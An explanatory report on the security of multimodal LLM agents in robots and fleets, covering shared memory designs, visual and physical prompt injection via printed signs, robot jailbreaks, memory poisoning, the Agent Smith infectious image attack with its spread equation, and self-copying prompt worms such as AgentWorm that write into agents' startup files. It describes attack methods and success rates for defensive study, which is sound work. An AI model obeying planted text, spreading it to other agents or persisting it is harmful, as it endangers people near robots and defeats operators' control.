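# Multimodal AI agents in factories, vehicles, disaster response and military missions: deployment and security

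## What multimodal agents are and how they share information

A multimodal LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM, the kind of software behind chatbots) to decide what to do next. It takes in pictures or sound as well as text, remembers past events, and acts through machines or tools, which can be as simple as a database search. Engineers call it an embodied agent when its actions move a physical machine, such as a warehouse robot, a drone or a car. A group of embodied agents can watch more of a site than one machine can, split up the work, and share what each has found. The channels they use to share information can also carry a mistake or a hostile instruction from one machine to the next.

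The grouping of factories, vehicles, disaster response and military missions comes from the introduction to *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a study of how one hostile image can spread through a crowd of simulated agents. One sentence lists these four settings, plus exploration, as applications for robots that share camera images and chat in pairs. It cites one work for each setting. The work on exploration is from 2000 and the other four date from 2014 to 2021, so all of them are robotics research from before LLM agents existed. The list describes where such agents were expected to be used, and nobody had surveyed where they were already in use.

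"Deployed" can mean different things in this field, so it helps to sort claims into three grades. A system is in service when an organisation uses it routinely, on trial when it is in a limited field test, and in research when it has worked only in a laboratory or a simulation. The grade matters for security because many attack experiments use simulated groups of agents, and their results apply to a real fleet only if its machines exchange information in a similar way.

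### One decision, from camera to wheels

*Industrial ReMEmbR* (Yammine, Wahidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a warehouse problem that shows all the parts of an agent at work. A fleet manager (conventional software that assigns orders and plans routes for dozens of mobile robots) keeps sending robots through an aisle half blocked by clutter that it has no record of. Each robot steers around the clutter by itself and loses time. A few days later, an operator notices that jobs ran late but cannot find out why.

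In the design that Yammine and colleagues built at the companies Idealworks and NVIDIA, the first robot to pass the clutter records a three-second video clip. A small computer on the robot converts the clip into three items:

- an embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers that serves as a search key;
- a set of vision tokens, the form in which a language model takes in a picture;
- a compressed copy of the video, from which an operator can later rebuild the scene.

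The robot uploads these with its position and the time but keeps the raw video on board. The uploaded records make up the memory bank.

Embeddings do much of the work here. The encoding software places video clips and written phrases in the same numerical space, so a clip of a blocked aisle lands near the words for one. The server keeps two reference points, one averaged from phrases about occupied aisles ($p_{occ}$) and one from phrases about clear aisles ($p_{clr}$). It marks a clip $v$ as "traffic" when

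$$v \cdot p_{occ} > v \cdot p_{clr}$$

that is, when the clip lies closer to the occupied phrases than to the clear ones. The server then stores this verdict in the same record, next to a short ready-made sentence that a language model can read.

Every ten seconds, a map program sends the agent the time and each robot's position to check whether another vehicle is directly ahead of that robot. The agent's central model is small and cannot read the whole memory bank at once, so it calls search tools that look up records by content, place or time, for up to three rounds. This step, called retrieval, determines which stored items the model receives. Another tool sends a question about any retrieved clip to a second model, which reads the vision tokens and writes a description. The agent answers yes or no, the zone on the map changes colour, and the fleet manager can account for the blocked aisle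 when it plans the next routes. The robot's own navigation software still controls the wheels and avoids obstacles.

So the language model influences where a robot goes, but not whether it brakes. It would be too slow to control braking, since computing the embedding alone takes almost 12 seconds on the robot's computer.

In a test on 914 frames from a simulated warehouse, the stored verdict correctly identified 73.8% of the frames with traffic and 68.7% of the clear ones. The agent's answer matched the stored verdict on 913 of the 914 frames, so the model repeated the memory's errors along with its correct verdicts. The system as a whole belongs in research. Yammine and colleagues call the encoding software on the robots a "deployed service", but they also write that "further engineering is required for production deployment", and they still list route planning around congestion as an extension.

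Other designs give the language model more direct control over a robot's movements. In *MEM* (2026), a high-level model keeps a running summary of events in plain language and issues a short instruction for the next subtask, which a low-level model converts into continuous robot movements. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) similarly uses one branch to decide what to do next and another to decide how to do it. A false statement in the summary could then affect the robot's next movement without passing through a fleet manager.

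*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes all such designs as one loop. The system combines the user's task, its memory and the latest observation into a picture of the world, which it uses to reason, form a plan and issue an action. The action changes the robot and its surroundings, and the next observation captures the change. Some newer models combine the middle steps in a single network, which leaves no written plan to inspect.

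### Three things called shared memory

Robot memory began as maps. *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* (2026) traces how engineers added object labels, timestamps and task records to those maps until a language model could query them. It also notes that most of this memory is still stored on a single robot. When robots do share it, "shared memory" can mean three quite different arrangements.

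One is a **common store**, a database that several agents write to and read from. The warehouse system works this way. *RoboOS-NeXT* (2025) keeps places and past events in one memory, together with a profile of each robot's abilities and current status. *InstAgent* (2026) is a system for mixed teams of robots, in which one robot's observations can support a later task that involves another. Each entry in its store holds an image, a caption, the position, the time and the name of the robot that made the observation. After a compromise, an operator could use the name to pull out everything that one robot wrote. Yammine and colleagues include position, heading and time in their list of fields for a memory record, but not the robot's name.

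In some systems, agents have **separate memories** that fill as they exchange information, with no central database. In Gu and colleagues' system, each agent has a model, a retrieval module, a history of recent text and an album of recent images. When two agents chat, one sends the other a question and an image from its album, and the other replies. Both save the question and answer, and the replying agent also saves the image. After enough chats, the albums overlap heavily. Histories and albums have a fixed length, so the oldest items drop out as new ones arrive.

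The last arrangement is a **shared context held by a planner**. A planner is a central model that assigns actions to several agents, and its context is the text it reads before each decision. In the simulations in *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023), that text contained the task, the previous steps, the position of every object, the actions open to each robot, and any objections from the robots' own models. The robots share this context only in the sense that one model uses it to choose actions for all of them. Including more history did not always improve results. On the warehouse task, the best design succeeded in 62.5% of runs when the context recorded only past states and actions, and in 52.5% when it also included the full dialogue.

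These differences determine how far a false item can spread. In a common store, every agent that searches the right place or topic can find it immediately. When agents exchange memories, it spreads one conversation at a time, and only to agents that talk to one that already has it. In a planner's context, it can change every robot's orders in a single step, but it disappears once it falls outside the planner's context window, unless something has copied it into later context.

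### Who sends messages to whom

Agents can look up information in memory and send each other messages. Chen and colleagues set out four patterns for which agents can message each other, and later work on robots still uses them. The table gives each pattern's abbreviation in the literature and its success rate on a simulated warehouse task, in which four to ten robots had to carry boxes to a target area without colliding.

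| Pattern | How the group reaches a decision | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Peers only (DMAS) | Each robot has its own model. The models take turns, each reading the earlier comments, until one of them issues the final plan. | 0% |
| Central plan, then peers (HMAS-1) | A planner proposes a first set of actions, and the robots' models then discuss it among themselves. | 5% |
| Planner with feedback (HMAS-2) | A planner proposes actions, each robot's model checks its own assignment, and the planner revises until all agree. | 62.5% |
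| Planner alone (CMAS) | One model assigns every action. | 15% |

Each figure covers 40 runs with a version of GPT-4 from 2023, so the absolute numbers are out of date, but the reasons for the ranking may still hold. Models in the peers-only pattern often repeated one another, or kept making the same proposal until useful information got lost. A planner with feedback did well because the robots' models caught errors such as an impending collision. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), a survey, similarly reports that planners working alone cannot correct themselves midway and get worse as the number of robots grows, while purely decentralised groups need a lot of communication. The survey relies partly on the results of Chen and colleagues, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

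Before the simulated robots moved, a rule-based program checked that each plan had the right format and used only actions on the robots' lists. Those lists included actions that would end in a collision, so a dangerous plan could pass the check. The planner had to avoid those actions itself.

*When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four patterns to study attacks, but leaves out the planner that works alone because its robots send each other nothing. The lack of messages between robots removes one path for an attack, but the planner still depends on descriptions of the world, and a false description can affect every robot it commands. The planner with feedback also has an indirect path between robots, because one robot's objection can change the planner's next assignment for another.

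Real systems need not match any one row of the table. In the warehouse design, the planner is ordinary fleet software and robots never message each other, but they still share information through a store. Each robot writes to the store, and the agent uses it to answer questions about all the others. The design therefore does more than a planner alone, although its message links look the same. Research on agents outside robotics describes something similar. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) cites a classification that lists a shared message pool as a communication structure separate from layered, centralised and decentralised ones. A map of a fleet therefore has to include the stores as well as the message links.

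### Accidents and attacks

Safety means freedom from accidents, whatever their cause, while security means freedom from hostile influence. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that crashes because it fails to see an obstacle. The crash is a safety failure if the vision system made an ordinary error, but a security failure if somebody put up a pattern designed to make the robot miss the obstacle.

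It can be hard to tell afterwards whether an attack or an ordinary fault caused an error. The simulated warehouse map marked roughly a quarter of the busy frames as clear even with no attacker present, so a wrong colour on such a map is weak evidence of an attack. Operators need to know the ordinary error rate before they can interpret an unusual error.

Three terms cover most of the attacks on these agents. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), maintains a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that provides official definitions. According to the OECD entry on the taxonomy, it now also covers prompt injection and the security of agents.

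A **jailbreak** is an input that makes a model break the rules its developers trained it to follow. A jailbroken chatbot produces forbidden text, and Li, Zheng and colleagues point out in *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) that a jailbroken robot can take a forbidden action. Even if the model agrees to the action, the robot may fail to carry it out because it lacks the skill or a collision limit stops it.

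**Prompt injection** is an instruction hidden in material that the agent should only read, but which the agent follows. Taxonomies call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from an attacker typing into the user's own channel. When the instruction reaches the agent through its camera, for example on a printed sign, it is a visual prompt injection. This can happen even when the camera works perfectly. Liu and colleagues attribute the fault to treating part of the scene as a command. Yammine and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their warehouse system, where a sign or screen in view could end up in the agent's context, and say that a protective layer is under development.

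**Memory poisoning** means planting false or hostile content in a memory bank so that it affects later decisions. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from the volunteer security guidance body OWASP, describes the problem as agents carrying untrusted input forward. An ordinary injection from a sign often ends when the sign leaves the camera's view, but a false record of a blocked aisle can come back in every later search about that aisle until somebody deletes it.

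## Finding the ways in: signs, speech and documents

To secure an agent, the operator first lists every input that an outsider can influence, then traces each one through the system to a physical action or a check that would block it. Liu and colleagues provide a checklist for this in their survey of embodied agents, which covers attacks collected up to August 2026. The checklist has twelve attack surfaces, or places where an attacker's influence can first enter. They classify each attack by the first thing it corrupts, because one symptom can have many causes. A delivery robot that drives to the wrong house may have read a hostile sign, received a false position or run a tampered model, and each needs a different repair.

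### One delivery robot, twelve ways in

Suppose a company runs robots that carry parcels along pavements. Customers order through an app, and a multimodal model on the company's server plans each trip. The robot has a camera, a microphone and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It keeps notes on past trips and receives reports from other robots. The table applies the twelve surfaces to this robot.

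| Way in | On the delivery robot | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Models and components | A downloaded vision model, a software update | Any behaviour, at a moment chosen in advance |
| User instructions | The app, spoken orders at the door | Destination, release of the parcel |
| Context and memory | Delivery notes, web pages, map results, old trip records | Route, choice of door, later trips |
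| Readable surroundings | Posters, door signs, screens, QR codes | Route, stopping, handover |
| Sensors | Patterns or light at the camera, noise at the microphone | Whether it detects a person or a kerb |
| World state | Its position, the list of nearby obstacles | Where it believes it can drive |
| Internal reasoning | The model's intermediate steps | The plan |
| Plans and goals | The list of stops | The order and place of deliveries |
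| Actions and tools | The commands to drive or to open the lid | Speed, access to the parcel |
| Network and outside services | The mobile link, the cloud model, passwords | Any command sent over the link |
| Other robots | Reports of blocked pavements | Route |
| Execution | Motor commands, the emergency stop | Movement, or the lack of it |

A passer-by can put up a poster, speak to the microphone or point a light at the camera. A customer can also write a delivery note. Most of the other ways in listed in the table require access to the company's software, network or suppliers, where ordinary computer security provides much of the protection.

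Research covers these rows unevenly. Half of the 58 attacks that Liu and colleagues collected involve sensors, and only two involve context and memory. They warn that these counts measure what researchers have studied, so an operator cannot assume that a row with few papers is safe.

The delivery note shows how to trace an input. The customer types it, the app stores it, and the planning model reads it along with the address. If the model treats the note as an instruction, it may add a stop, and the driving software will carry out the new plan. A hostile poster enters through the camera but follows the same path once it reaches the planning model. A single check after the planning model that compares the destination with the original order would catch a false destination from either source. It would not stop a poster that makes the robot open its lid at the right address.

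### Why a model can take a sign for an order

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the working of a vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images) as

$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I),\, f_t(p)\big)$$

Here $f_v$ converts the camera image $I$ into numbers, and $f_t$ does the same for the operator's written instructions $p$. The language model $f_l$ combines both results, which share one numerical space, into an output $y$. Words on a poster arrive as part of $I$, and the model can read them. The formula does not record who has the right to give orders. Training can make a model tend to give more weight to the operator's words, but this can fail.

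Older attacks on cameras used patterns that mean nothing to a person but make a recognition program miss an object or mistake a stop sign for something else. An attacker usually had to compute the pattern against a particular program. Of the 29 attacks on visual perception that Li and colleagues tabulate, 20 assume full access to the model's internals. An attack that uses a readable sign needs no such access, and it relies on the camera and the model working correctly. Liu and colleagues therefore separate the two in their checklist. More robust image recognition helps against disruptive patterns, while readable signs call for rules about what the text in a scene is allowed to affect.

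### CHAI: four tasks and a real vehicle

CHAI stands for "Command Hijacking against embodied AI". The attacker never touches the robot or its software, but Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker can send test questions to the same model and knows the robot's task and standing instructions. A search program then tries different wordings and colours on practice images. Since the attacker cannot know exactly what the camera will see, one sign has to work from many views.

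The tests covered four tasks:

- **Emergency landing.** A drone chooses between an empty rooftop and a crowded one, and the sign is on the crowded one.
- **Driving.** A car has stopped for pedestrians, and the attacker wants it to move or turn.
- **Aerial tracking.** A police drone looks for a patrol car, and the sign is on a civilian car.
- **A real robotic vehicle.** It has stopped behind another vehicle, and the attacker wants it to drive on and collide.

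The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model produced the answer the attacker wanted. The figures for the first three tasks come from images that the search program had not used. The two models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a much smaller model that anyone can download.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
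| Driving | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Aerial tracking | 0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Real vehicle, sign beside the route | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

The columns without a sign matter. InternVL gave the dangerous driving answer in a third of cases with no attacker present, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o almost never made these mistakes unprompted, and nearly all of its failures came from the sign. (The paper's introduction mentions a peak of 95.5%, but the highest figure in its main results is 92.5%.)

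When signs were digitally added to driving images, attempts to make the car proceed worked 84.2% of the time against GPT-4o. Printed signs worked slightly more often, even in poor light. Against InternVL, the digital signs worked 55.2% of the time, about as often as the printed sign on the obstacle and more often than the one beside the route. The real-vehicle figures come from photographs taken from the robot's position, with the model choosing a command for each one. In a separate simulation of a drone's flight from approach to landing, a sign diverted the drone to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs.

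GPT-4o's written reasoning shows how this happened. It described the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision if the car moved forward, then cited the sign as a reason to think moving was safe.

Wording mattered more than appearance, although both contributed. On the landing task with GPT-4o, attacks with good colours but poorly chosen words succeeded 6.3% of the time, those with good words in plain colours 25.5%, and those using the full method 72.8%. An attacker who writes the first command that comes to mind would probably succeed less often than the headline figures.

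Burbano and colleagues discuss defences but test none. They suggest filters for text in images, training that makes models less likely to obey such text, and mathematical guarantees like those developed against older attacks that used image patterns. They doubt that a robot in a public street could accept instructions only from people it can authenticate, because it may need to respond to strangers. Self-driving cars already have trouble with road workers who hold up signs.

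### An attacker who only knows the robot's name

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes a weaker attacker, who cannot query the target system and does not know what its user has asked. The attacker knows only public information, such as the system's name, and can leave a sign addressed to the agent by name where its camera will pass. In a small demonstration with four chatbots, all four obeyed a sign that used the right name and ignored one that used the wrong name. Two also obeyed a sign with no name, so keeping the name private would be simple but only partly effective.

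The main tests used ten models from the GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1 and Llama 3.2 families. The models answered questions, planned tasks and gave directions in simulated streets and buildings. Success rates mostly exceeded 70% and reached 98%. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the clear exception, at 16 to 35%, which Ling and colleagues attribute to its weaker reading of text in images. They then had six of the models navigate a real ground vehicle with a camera. Success rates there ranged from 80% for a Llama model to 98% for three others, with GPT-4o at 95%.

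In these figures, an attack counts as successful if the attacker's target word appears in the model's output. This is a looser test than requiring a collision or a wrong turn, and an answer that quoted the sign in order to reject it could also count as a success.

The signs worked best when they were easy to read. They succeeded 81 to 99% of the time at one metre but only 5 to 36% at five metres. At 60 degrees from head-on, the success rate was only 3 to 31%, although Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to viewing angle. Darkness made less difference, with rates of 55 to 97% at night. Distance gives a moving robot limited protection, because a sign on its route looks larger as the robot approaches.

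Both studies found that printed text alone can redirect a real vehicle, and that it does so most of the time with GPT-4o, the only model they both tested. Both found that the choice of words can decide whether a sign works at all. They also attribute some of the differences between models to how well each model reads, so an upgrade to better vision could make a robot easier to mislead. Their results on foreign languages agree only for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues show it following signs in Chinese and Spanish, and Ling and colleagues measured 88% for both languages. GPT-4 Turbo, however, fell from 98% in English to about 20% in those languages.

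### Plain notes and newer models

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) used 20 fixed notes instead of searching for the most effective sign. They placed each note on a table where a robot arm was to sort fruit and vegetables, and showed photographs of the scene to three models. The attacker needs only to leave a piece of paper in view. Over 5,670 trials, the notes succeeded 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. The models only returned written plans, which the arm did not carry out, although Liu and colleagues list the study as validated on a real robot.

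The attack succeeded more often when the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule instead of naming only the correct basket. Its success rate rose from 19.2% to 31.8% for GPT-4o and from 21.3% to 41.2% for Gemini. In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's stated reasons mentioned the note. An operator who logs those reasons can at least search them for text that the robot should have ignored.

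All the models in these three studies date from 2024 or 2025, and newer generations have replaced most of them. A model's age alone does not predict how well it resists. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a year newer than GPT-4o and did slightly worse, while Qwen3-VL, also from 2025, resisted nearly every note. The published rates are therefore not a reliable estimate for a robot with a 2026 model, which could do better or worse. They do justify testing the actual robot with a few printed signs, and repeating the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

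### Spoken and typed commands

An attacker who can speak or type to a robot is already using the channel meant for orders. The remaining obstacle is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which a jailbreak tries to overcome. Liu and colleagues describe RoboPAIR, a program that automatically searches for wordings that make a robot act unsafely. It worked on simulated and real robots, and with different degrees of access to the model. Another project, BadRobot, drew attention to a mismatch between what a robot says and what it does, so a refusal in the chat does not prove that the action is safe.

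A jailbreak can cause harm only if the model accepts the request, turns it into a workable plan, and has a machine that can carry it out. Many attempts fail at the last step, so Liu and colleagues conclude that studies that count only how often the model agrees overstate the physical danger. The best-known attacks of this kind date from 2024 and 2025, before the current models.

Even without an attacker, wording can change what a robot does. *On the Vulnerability of LLM/VLM-Controlled Robotics* (2024) shows cases in which a simulated arm followed a typed command correctly, but picked up the wrong object and put it in the wrong place when the command was politely reworded with the same meaning. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

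Speech makes attacks easier, because anyone within earshot can try one if the robot does not check who is talking. The attacker may not even need to make a harmful request. Liu and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which false safety warnings, some of them spoken, made robots stop repeatedly. This is a nuisance with a delivery robot, but a rescue robot might stop when somebody needs it.

### Documents and tool results

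An agent also reads text that isn't meant as an order to it, such as manuals, web pages, delivery notes and database search results. An attacker needs a way to write something the agent will later retrieve, but may never need to go near the robot. In one attack that Liu and colleagues summarise, the attacker altered a few of the worked examples given to a model with its instructions. The model then wrote faulty robot programs, but only when a chosen word or object was present. The model's software was unchanged, so checking its files would have found nothing.

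The collection contains only two such attacks, too few to estimate how often they would work on a robot in service. Exposure is easier to judge, because an operator can list every source from which the agent retrieves text and check who can edit it. A poisoned page can reach every robot that retrieves it, not only those within sight of a sign.

### What an operator can do at the input

The most direct remedy is to accept orders only through an authenticated channel and to treat everything else as information. Liu and colleagues propose labelling each item with its source, its time and what it may influence. The delivery robot could then use a house number to confirm that it has arrived, but no text in view could change the destination or open the lid. Ordinary software outside the language model would have to enforce those limits, because text that can make the model ignore its instructions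 can also make it ignore a label. This remedy is harder to apply to road vehicles, because they must obey some of the signs they see.

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three simpler defences against their 20 notes. Adding an instruction to disregard text in the scene was 75 to 100% effective, depending on the model. A two-stage procedure with a verification step was 85 to 100% effective, and covering all text in the image before passing it to the model was 100% effective. None of these defences harmed the sorting task, which required no reading. However, the tests used fixed notes in one position, and an attacker who knows about a defence may design a sign to get past it.

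Ling and colleagues also found that covering all text gave the strongest protection, but they explain more fully how this hides signs and labels the robot needs. Covering only text with suspicious keywords left more of these visible but let more attacks through, because a hostile sign can use ordinary words. A delivery robot could avoid part of this problem by covering all text while it drives and reading only the door number once it has stopped, though this would still need testing.

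A second sensor can guard against the worst physical outcomes. In the collision test on the real vehicle, a distance sensor wired to the brakes would have detected the obstacle regardless of the sign's text. The sensor has to act without the language model's approval, because Liu and colleagues list an attack that fed a model false lidar readings as well as false text and speech. They report no measured success rate for this kind of cross-check against signs, and a distance sensor cannot detect a wrong address. Checks that stop the robot also cause a delay with each false alarm, and an attacker can trigger false alarms on purpose. The operator therefore needs to decide who can restart a stopped robot, and how quickly.

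## How far one compromised agent can spread

A hostile sign or a false delivery note reaches one agent first. Whether it spreads depends on how often that agent passes the content to others and how long each of them keeps it. Gu and colleagues use both quantities in an equation from epidemiology. The equation is easy to calculate for a real fleet, but the accuracy of the result depends on the assumptions behind it.

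### The spread equation

An agent is a carrier while its memory bank holds the hostile item. In each round, the N agents pair off at random, and one agent in each pair questions the other. Only the replying agent saves its partner's image, so only the questioner can pass the item on. The transmission rate β is the chance that a carrier asking the question passes the item to a clean partner. The recovery rate γ is the chance per round that a carrier loses the item.

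Let c be the share of agents that are carriers. The equation follows in four steps:

1. A pair can produce a new carrier only if the questioner carries the item and the other agent is clean. With random pairing, the probability of this is c(1 − c).
2. The item then passes with probability β, so each pair adds βc(1 − c) carriers on average.
3. N agents form N/2 pairs, so the share of carriers rises by βc(1 − c)/2 per round.
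4. Meanwhile a fraction γ of the carriers lose the item, which lowers the share by γc.

Treating time as continuous gives

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c$$

The share stops changing when the gain equals the loss. Setting the right-hand side to zero and dividing by c gives the long-run share:

$$c^* = 1 - \frac{2\gamma}{\beta}$$

This is above zero only if β > 2γ. Otherwise, the infection dies out from any starting point. The reason is easiest to see at the beginning, when almost every partner is clean. A carrier asks the question in half of its chats, so it creates β/2 new carriers per round. It stays a carrier for 1/γ rounds on average, so it creates β/(2γ) new carriers over that time. Epidemiologists call this the reproduction number, R, and an infection grows if R is above 1.

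For a growing infection that starts with one carrier in a large group, the number of rounds needed to reach a share $c_T$ is

$$T = \frac{2}{\beta-2\gamma}\left[\ln N + \ln\frac{c_T(\beta-2\gamma)}{\beta-2\gamma-c_T\beta}\right]$$

The number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of N, the number of agents, because early spread is exponential: each new carrier can create more carriers. Making the group ten times larger therefore adds only a fixed number of rounds. With β = 1 and γ = 0, going from a million agents to a billion adds about 14 rounds.

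Gu and colleagues also define α, the chance that a carrier behaves harmfully in a given round. The spread equation does not include α, so an agent can pass the item on while behaving normally. Several later experiments found such silent carriers.

### A fleet of 200 robots

Take 200 robots, one of them a carrier, with β = 0.6 and γ = 0.1. The reproduction number is 3, and half the fleet carries the item after

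$$T = \frac{2}{0.4}\left[\ln 200 + \ln 2\right] \approx 30 \text{ rounds}$$

The equation gives about 7 carriers after 10 rounds, 39 after 20 and 100 after 30. The number then levels off near 133, or 67% of the fleet, where as many robots receive the item as lose it in each round. A fleet of 2,000 would need only 11 or 12 more rounds than this fleet of 200 to reach half.

How long the operator has before half the fleet is compromised depends on how often the robots exchange information. It is half an hour if they do so every minute, and ten days if they do so once per eight-hour shift.

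Now suppose the operator raises γ to 0.3, for instance by clearing memories more often. R falls to exactly 1 and the infection dies out, but extremely slowly. Under the equation, the infected share takes about 670 rounds to halve. With γ = 0.4, it halves every seven rounds, so it is worth aiming well past the threshold. Lowering β has a similar effect. If γ stays at 0.1, the infection dies out when β is 0.2 or less.

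The equation describes averages, which is reasonable for thousands of agents, but a single first carrier may lose the item before passing it on. With β = 0.6 and γ = 0.1, chance losses like this end the outbreak in roughly a quarter of cases. One test in which nothing spread is therefore weak evidence that a fleet is safe.

### The Agent Smith experiment

Gu and colleagues tested the idea on simulated agents built on LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023. Each agent had an invented personality, an album of ten images and a history of its last three exchanges, and the agents only chatted about pictures. The attacker had full access to the model and the retrieval system, as well as a sample of earlier chats, and used these to compute small changes to one image. The changes were designed to make any agent with the image in its album retrieve it first in every search, and to make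 both agents in the chat produce a harmful sentence chosen by the attacker.

With one carrier among 256 agents, 90% had produced the sentence at least once after about 15 to 17 rounds. In round 24, about 98% or more produced it in that round. These figures slightly understate the effect because only exact copies of the sentence counted.

Gu and colleagues tried two ordinary prompt injections, one written into an image and one planted in a chat history, and neither worked even on the first agent. This result may not hold for newer models. Printed signs redirected GPT-4o most of the time in the experiments described earlier, and a model that readily follows written instructions could also pass them on to other agents. An attacker who had to jailbreak the agents individually, one per round, would have reached at most 32 of the 256 in 32 rounds.

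Album size affects γ because a small album loses the hostile image sooner. With albums of two images, 90% of agents had produced the sentence after 19 to 20 rounds, compared with about 16 rounds for albums of ten. In round 16 alone, 44 to 56% of agents were affected with the small albums and 78 to 90% with the large ones. Losing the image sooner therefore slowed the spread but didn't stop it. One likely reason is that γ isn't constant. Once most partners are carriers, the image that replaces the hostile one is often another copy of it.

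A longer memory can slow the spread. In most versions of the test, the spread was slightly faster with albums of six images than with albums of ten, because a larger album also holds more harmless images that compete in the search.

Some attempts failed when the attacker could change only a very thin border of the image. In these runs, the infection grew slowly, collapsed or stayed small. The agents carrying the image still retrieved it and sent it on, so it kept spreading, but their answers no longer matched the target sentence. Some of these answers were still harmful and differed from the target by only a few words.

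The paper's title refers to one million agents, but its account of that run is inconsistent. In the caption of their opening figure, Gu and colleagues describe feeding the image to one randomly selected agent. In the main text and appendix, they write that they placed it in 1,024 albums to save computing time. The run took nearly a month on eight graphics processors. Starting from one carrier would add about 14 rounds if β were 1 and γ were 0, so the equation still supports the general claim, but the million-agent run did not demonstrate spread from a single agent.

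In another test, nearly all agents produced a chosen command in the format that software uses to call a tool. The tool was a placeholder that printed a line of text, so the test shows that an infected agent could issue a command, but not that a robot would carry it out.

### How real systems differ

None of the robot systems described so far pairs its machines at random. If robots exchange messages only with fixed partners, an infection can spread only along those links and may run out of uninfected neighbours. If robots share a common store, they can read a false record directly, without it passing from robot to robot. The equation would therefore overestimate the spread in some fleets and greatly underestimate it in others.

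The attack also needs a known model. A company that buys 200 identical robots probably runs the same model on all of them, which helps an attacker who can download that model. A closed model would deny the attacker the access that Gu and colleagues assumed. Mixing models offers less protection than one might expect. In a group that was half LLaVA and half InstructBLIP, another open model, the image still infected nearly every agent, although Gu and colleagues had computed it against both models.

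All the simulated agents searched their albums with the same retrieval software, and the attacker tuned the image so that those searches would return it. The warehouse agent built by Yammine and colleagues can also search by place and time, so an image would have to come from the right aisle at the right moment to be retrieved. That should lower β, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

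Finally, the attacker's pattern has to survive when the image is sent. The warehouse robots upload only converted and compressed video, which might lose a carefully computed pattern. Gu and colleagues resized, mirrored and compressed images in transit, and the infection still spread. However, they had designed the attack to withstand those changes and allowed more visible alterations to the image. A change the attacker didn't expect could disrupt the attack more effectively.

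Together, these differences make an Agent Smith outbreak unlikely in a fleet like the warehouse one. They offer much less protection against hostile text, which needs no computed pattern and can still work on a different model.

### Text that copies itself

Two projects from 2024 showed that text can spread between agents. One of them, Morris II, named after a 1988 internet worm, targeted email assistants. Zhang, Wei and colleagues explain in *AgentWorm* (2026) that it travelled through the store of documents the assistant searches before it writes, and that it stopped once the assistant no longer retrieved the poisoned email. IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* reports that it worked both as text and inside an image file, but that its developers never tried it on a publicly available assistant.

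In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari sent hostile instructions directly from one model to the next. Zha and Wang (2026) point out in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* that neither attack lasted from one session to another. In the equation, γ was high because ending the session removed the text. The attacks of 2026 persist by writing the text into files that an agent rereads every time it starts.

### AgentWorm

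Zhang and colleagues attacked OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an agent on its owner's computer. The agent can run commands, edit files, and exchange messages with people and other agents in chat services. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. Each time it starts, it loads text files with instructions for the agent's behavior. The agent can edit these files.

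The attacker needs only the access of an ordinary chat member. Two of the three routes also require a web page or an add-on in OpenClaw's public marketplace. The hostile text gets an agent to copy it into its startup instructions. The agent then follows that text after each restart and repeats it to other agents in shared channels.

Zhang and colleagues tested unmodified copies of the program on an isolated network with a simulated chat service. They infected the first agent by hand, then let the agents talk for up to three attempts of eight turns each. A trial counted as a success only if the second agent saved the text, carried out the attacker's test command after a restart, and offered the text to others in a new conversation.

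Of 2,250 trials with five models, 63% succeeded. A second test measured how far the text travelled by itself, up to five hops (transfers from one agent to the next).

| Route | Success, all five models | Average chain, out of 5 hops | Success per hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a web page | 51% | 4.1 | 86% |
| Add-on from the marketplace | 82% | 4.8 | 96% |
| Direct message | 55% | 3.0 | 74% |

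The per-hop figures are higher than those in the first column, probably because the chains ran on Minimax-M2.5, the study's default model and its most compliant. Each row covers only 30 chains. The direct message did worst because each agent had to write the text out again, and it became vaguer each time. A web page or an add-on stays the same however many agents pass on the link.

The attack's success rate varied widely between models, at 40% of trials for Kimi-K2.5 and 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Repeated attempts also made success more likely. Against DeepSeek-V3.2, the attack worked 54% of the time on the first attempt and 78% of the time within three. A test that measures β from a single message could therefore underestimate it.

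The recovery results were more worrying. The text survived five restarts in all 90 trials, and no agent removed it. Without human intervention, the recovery rate γ was zero, so an infection would not die out at any β above zero.

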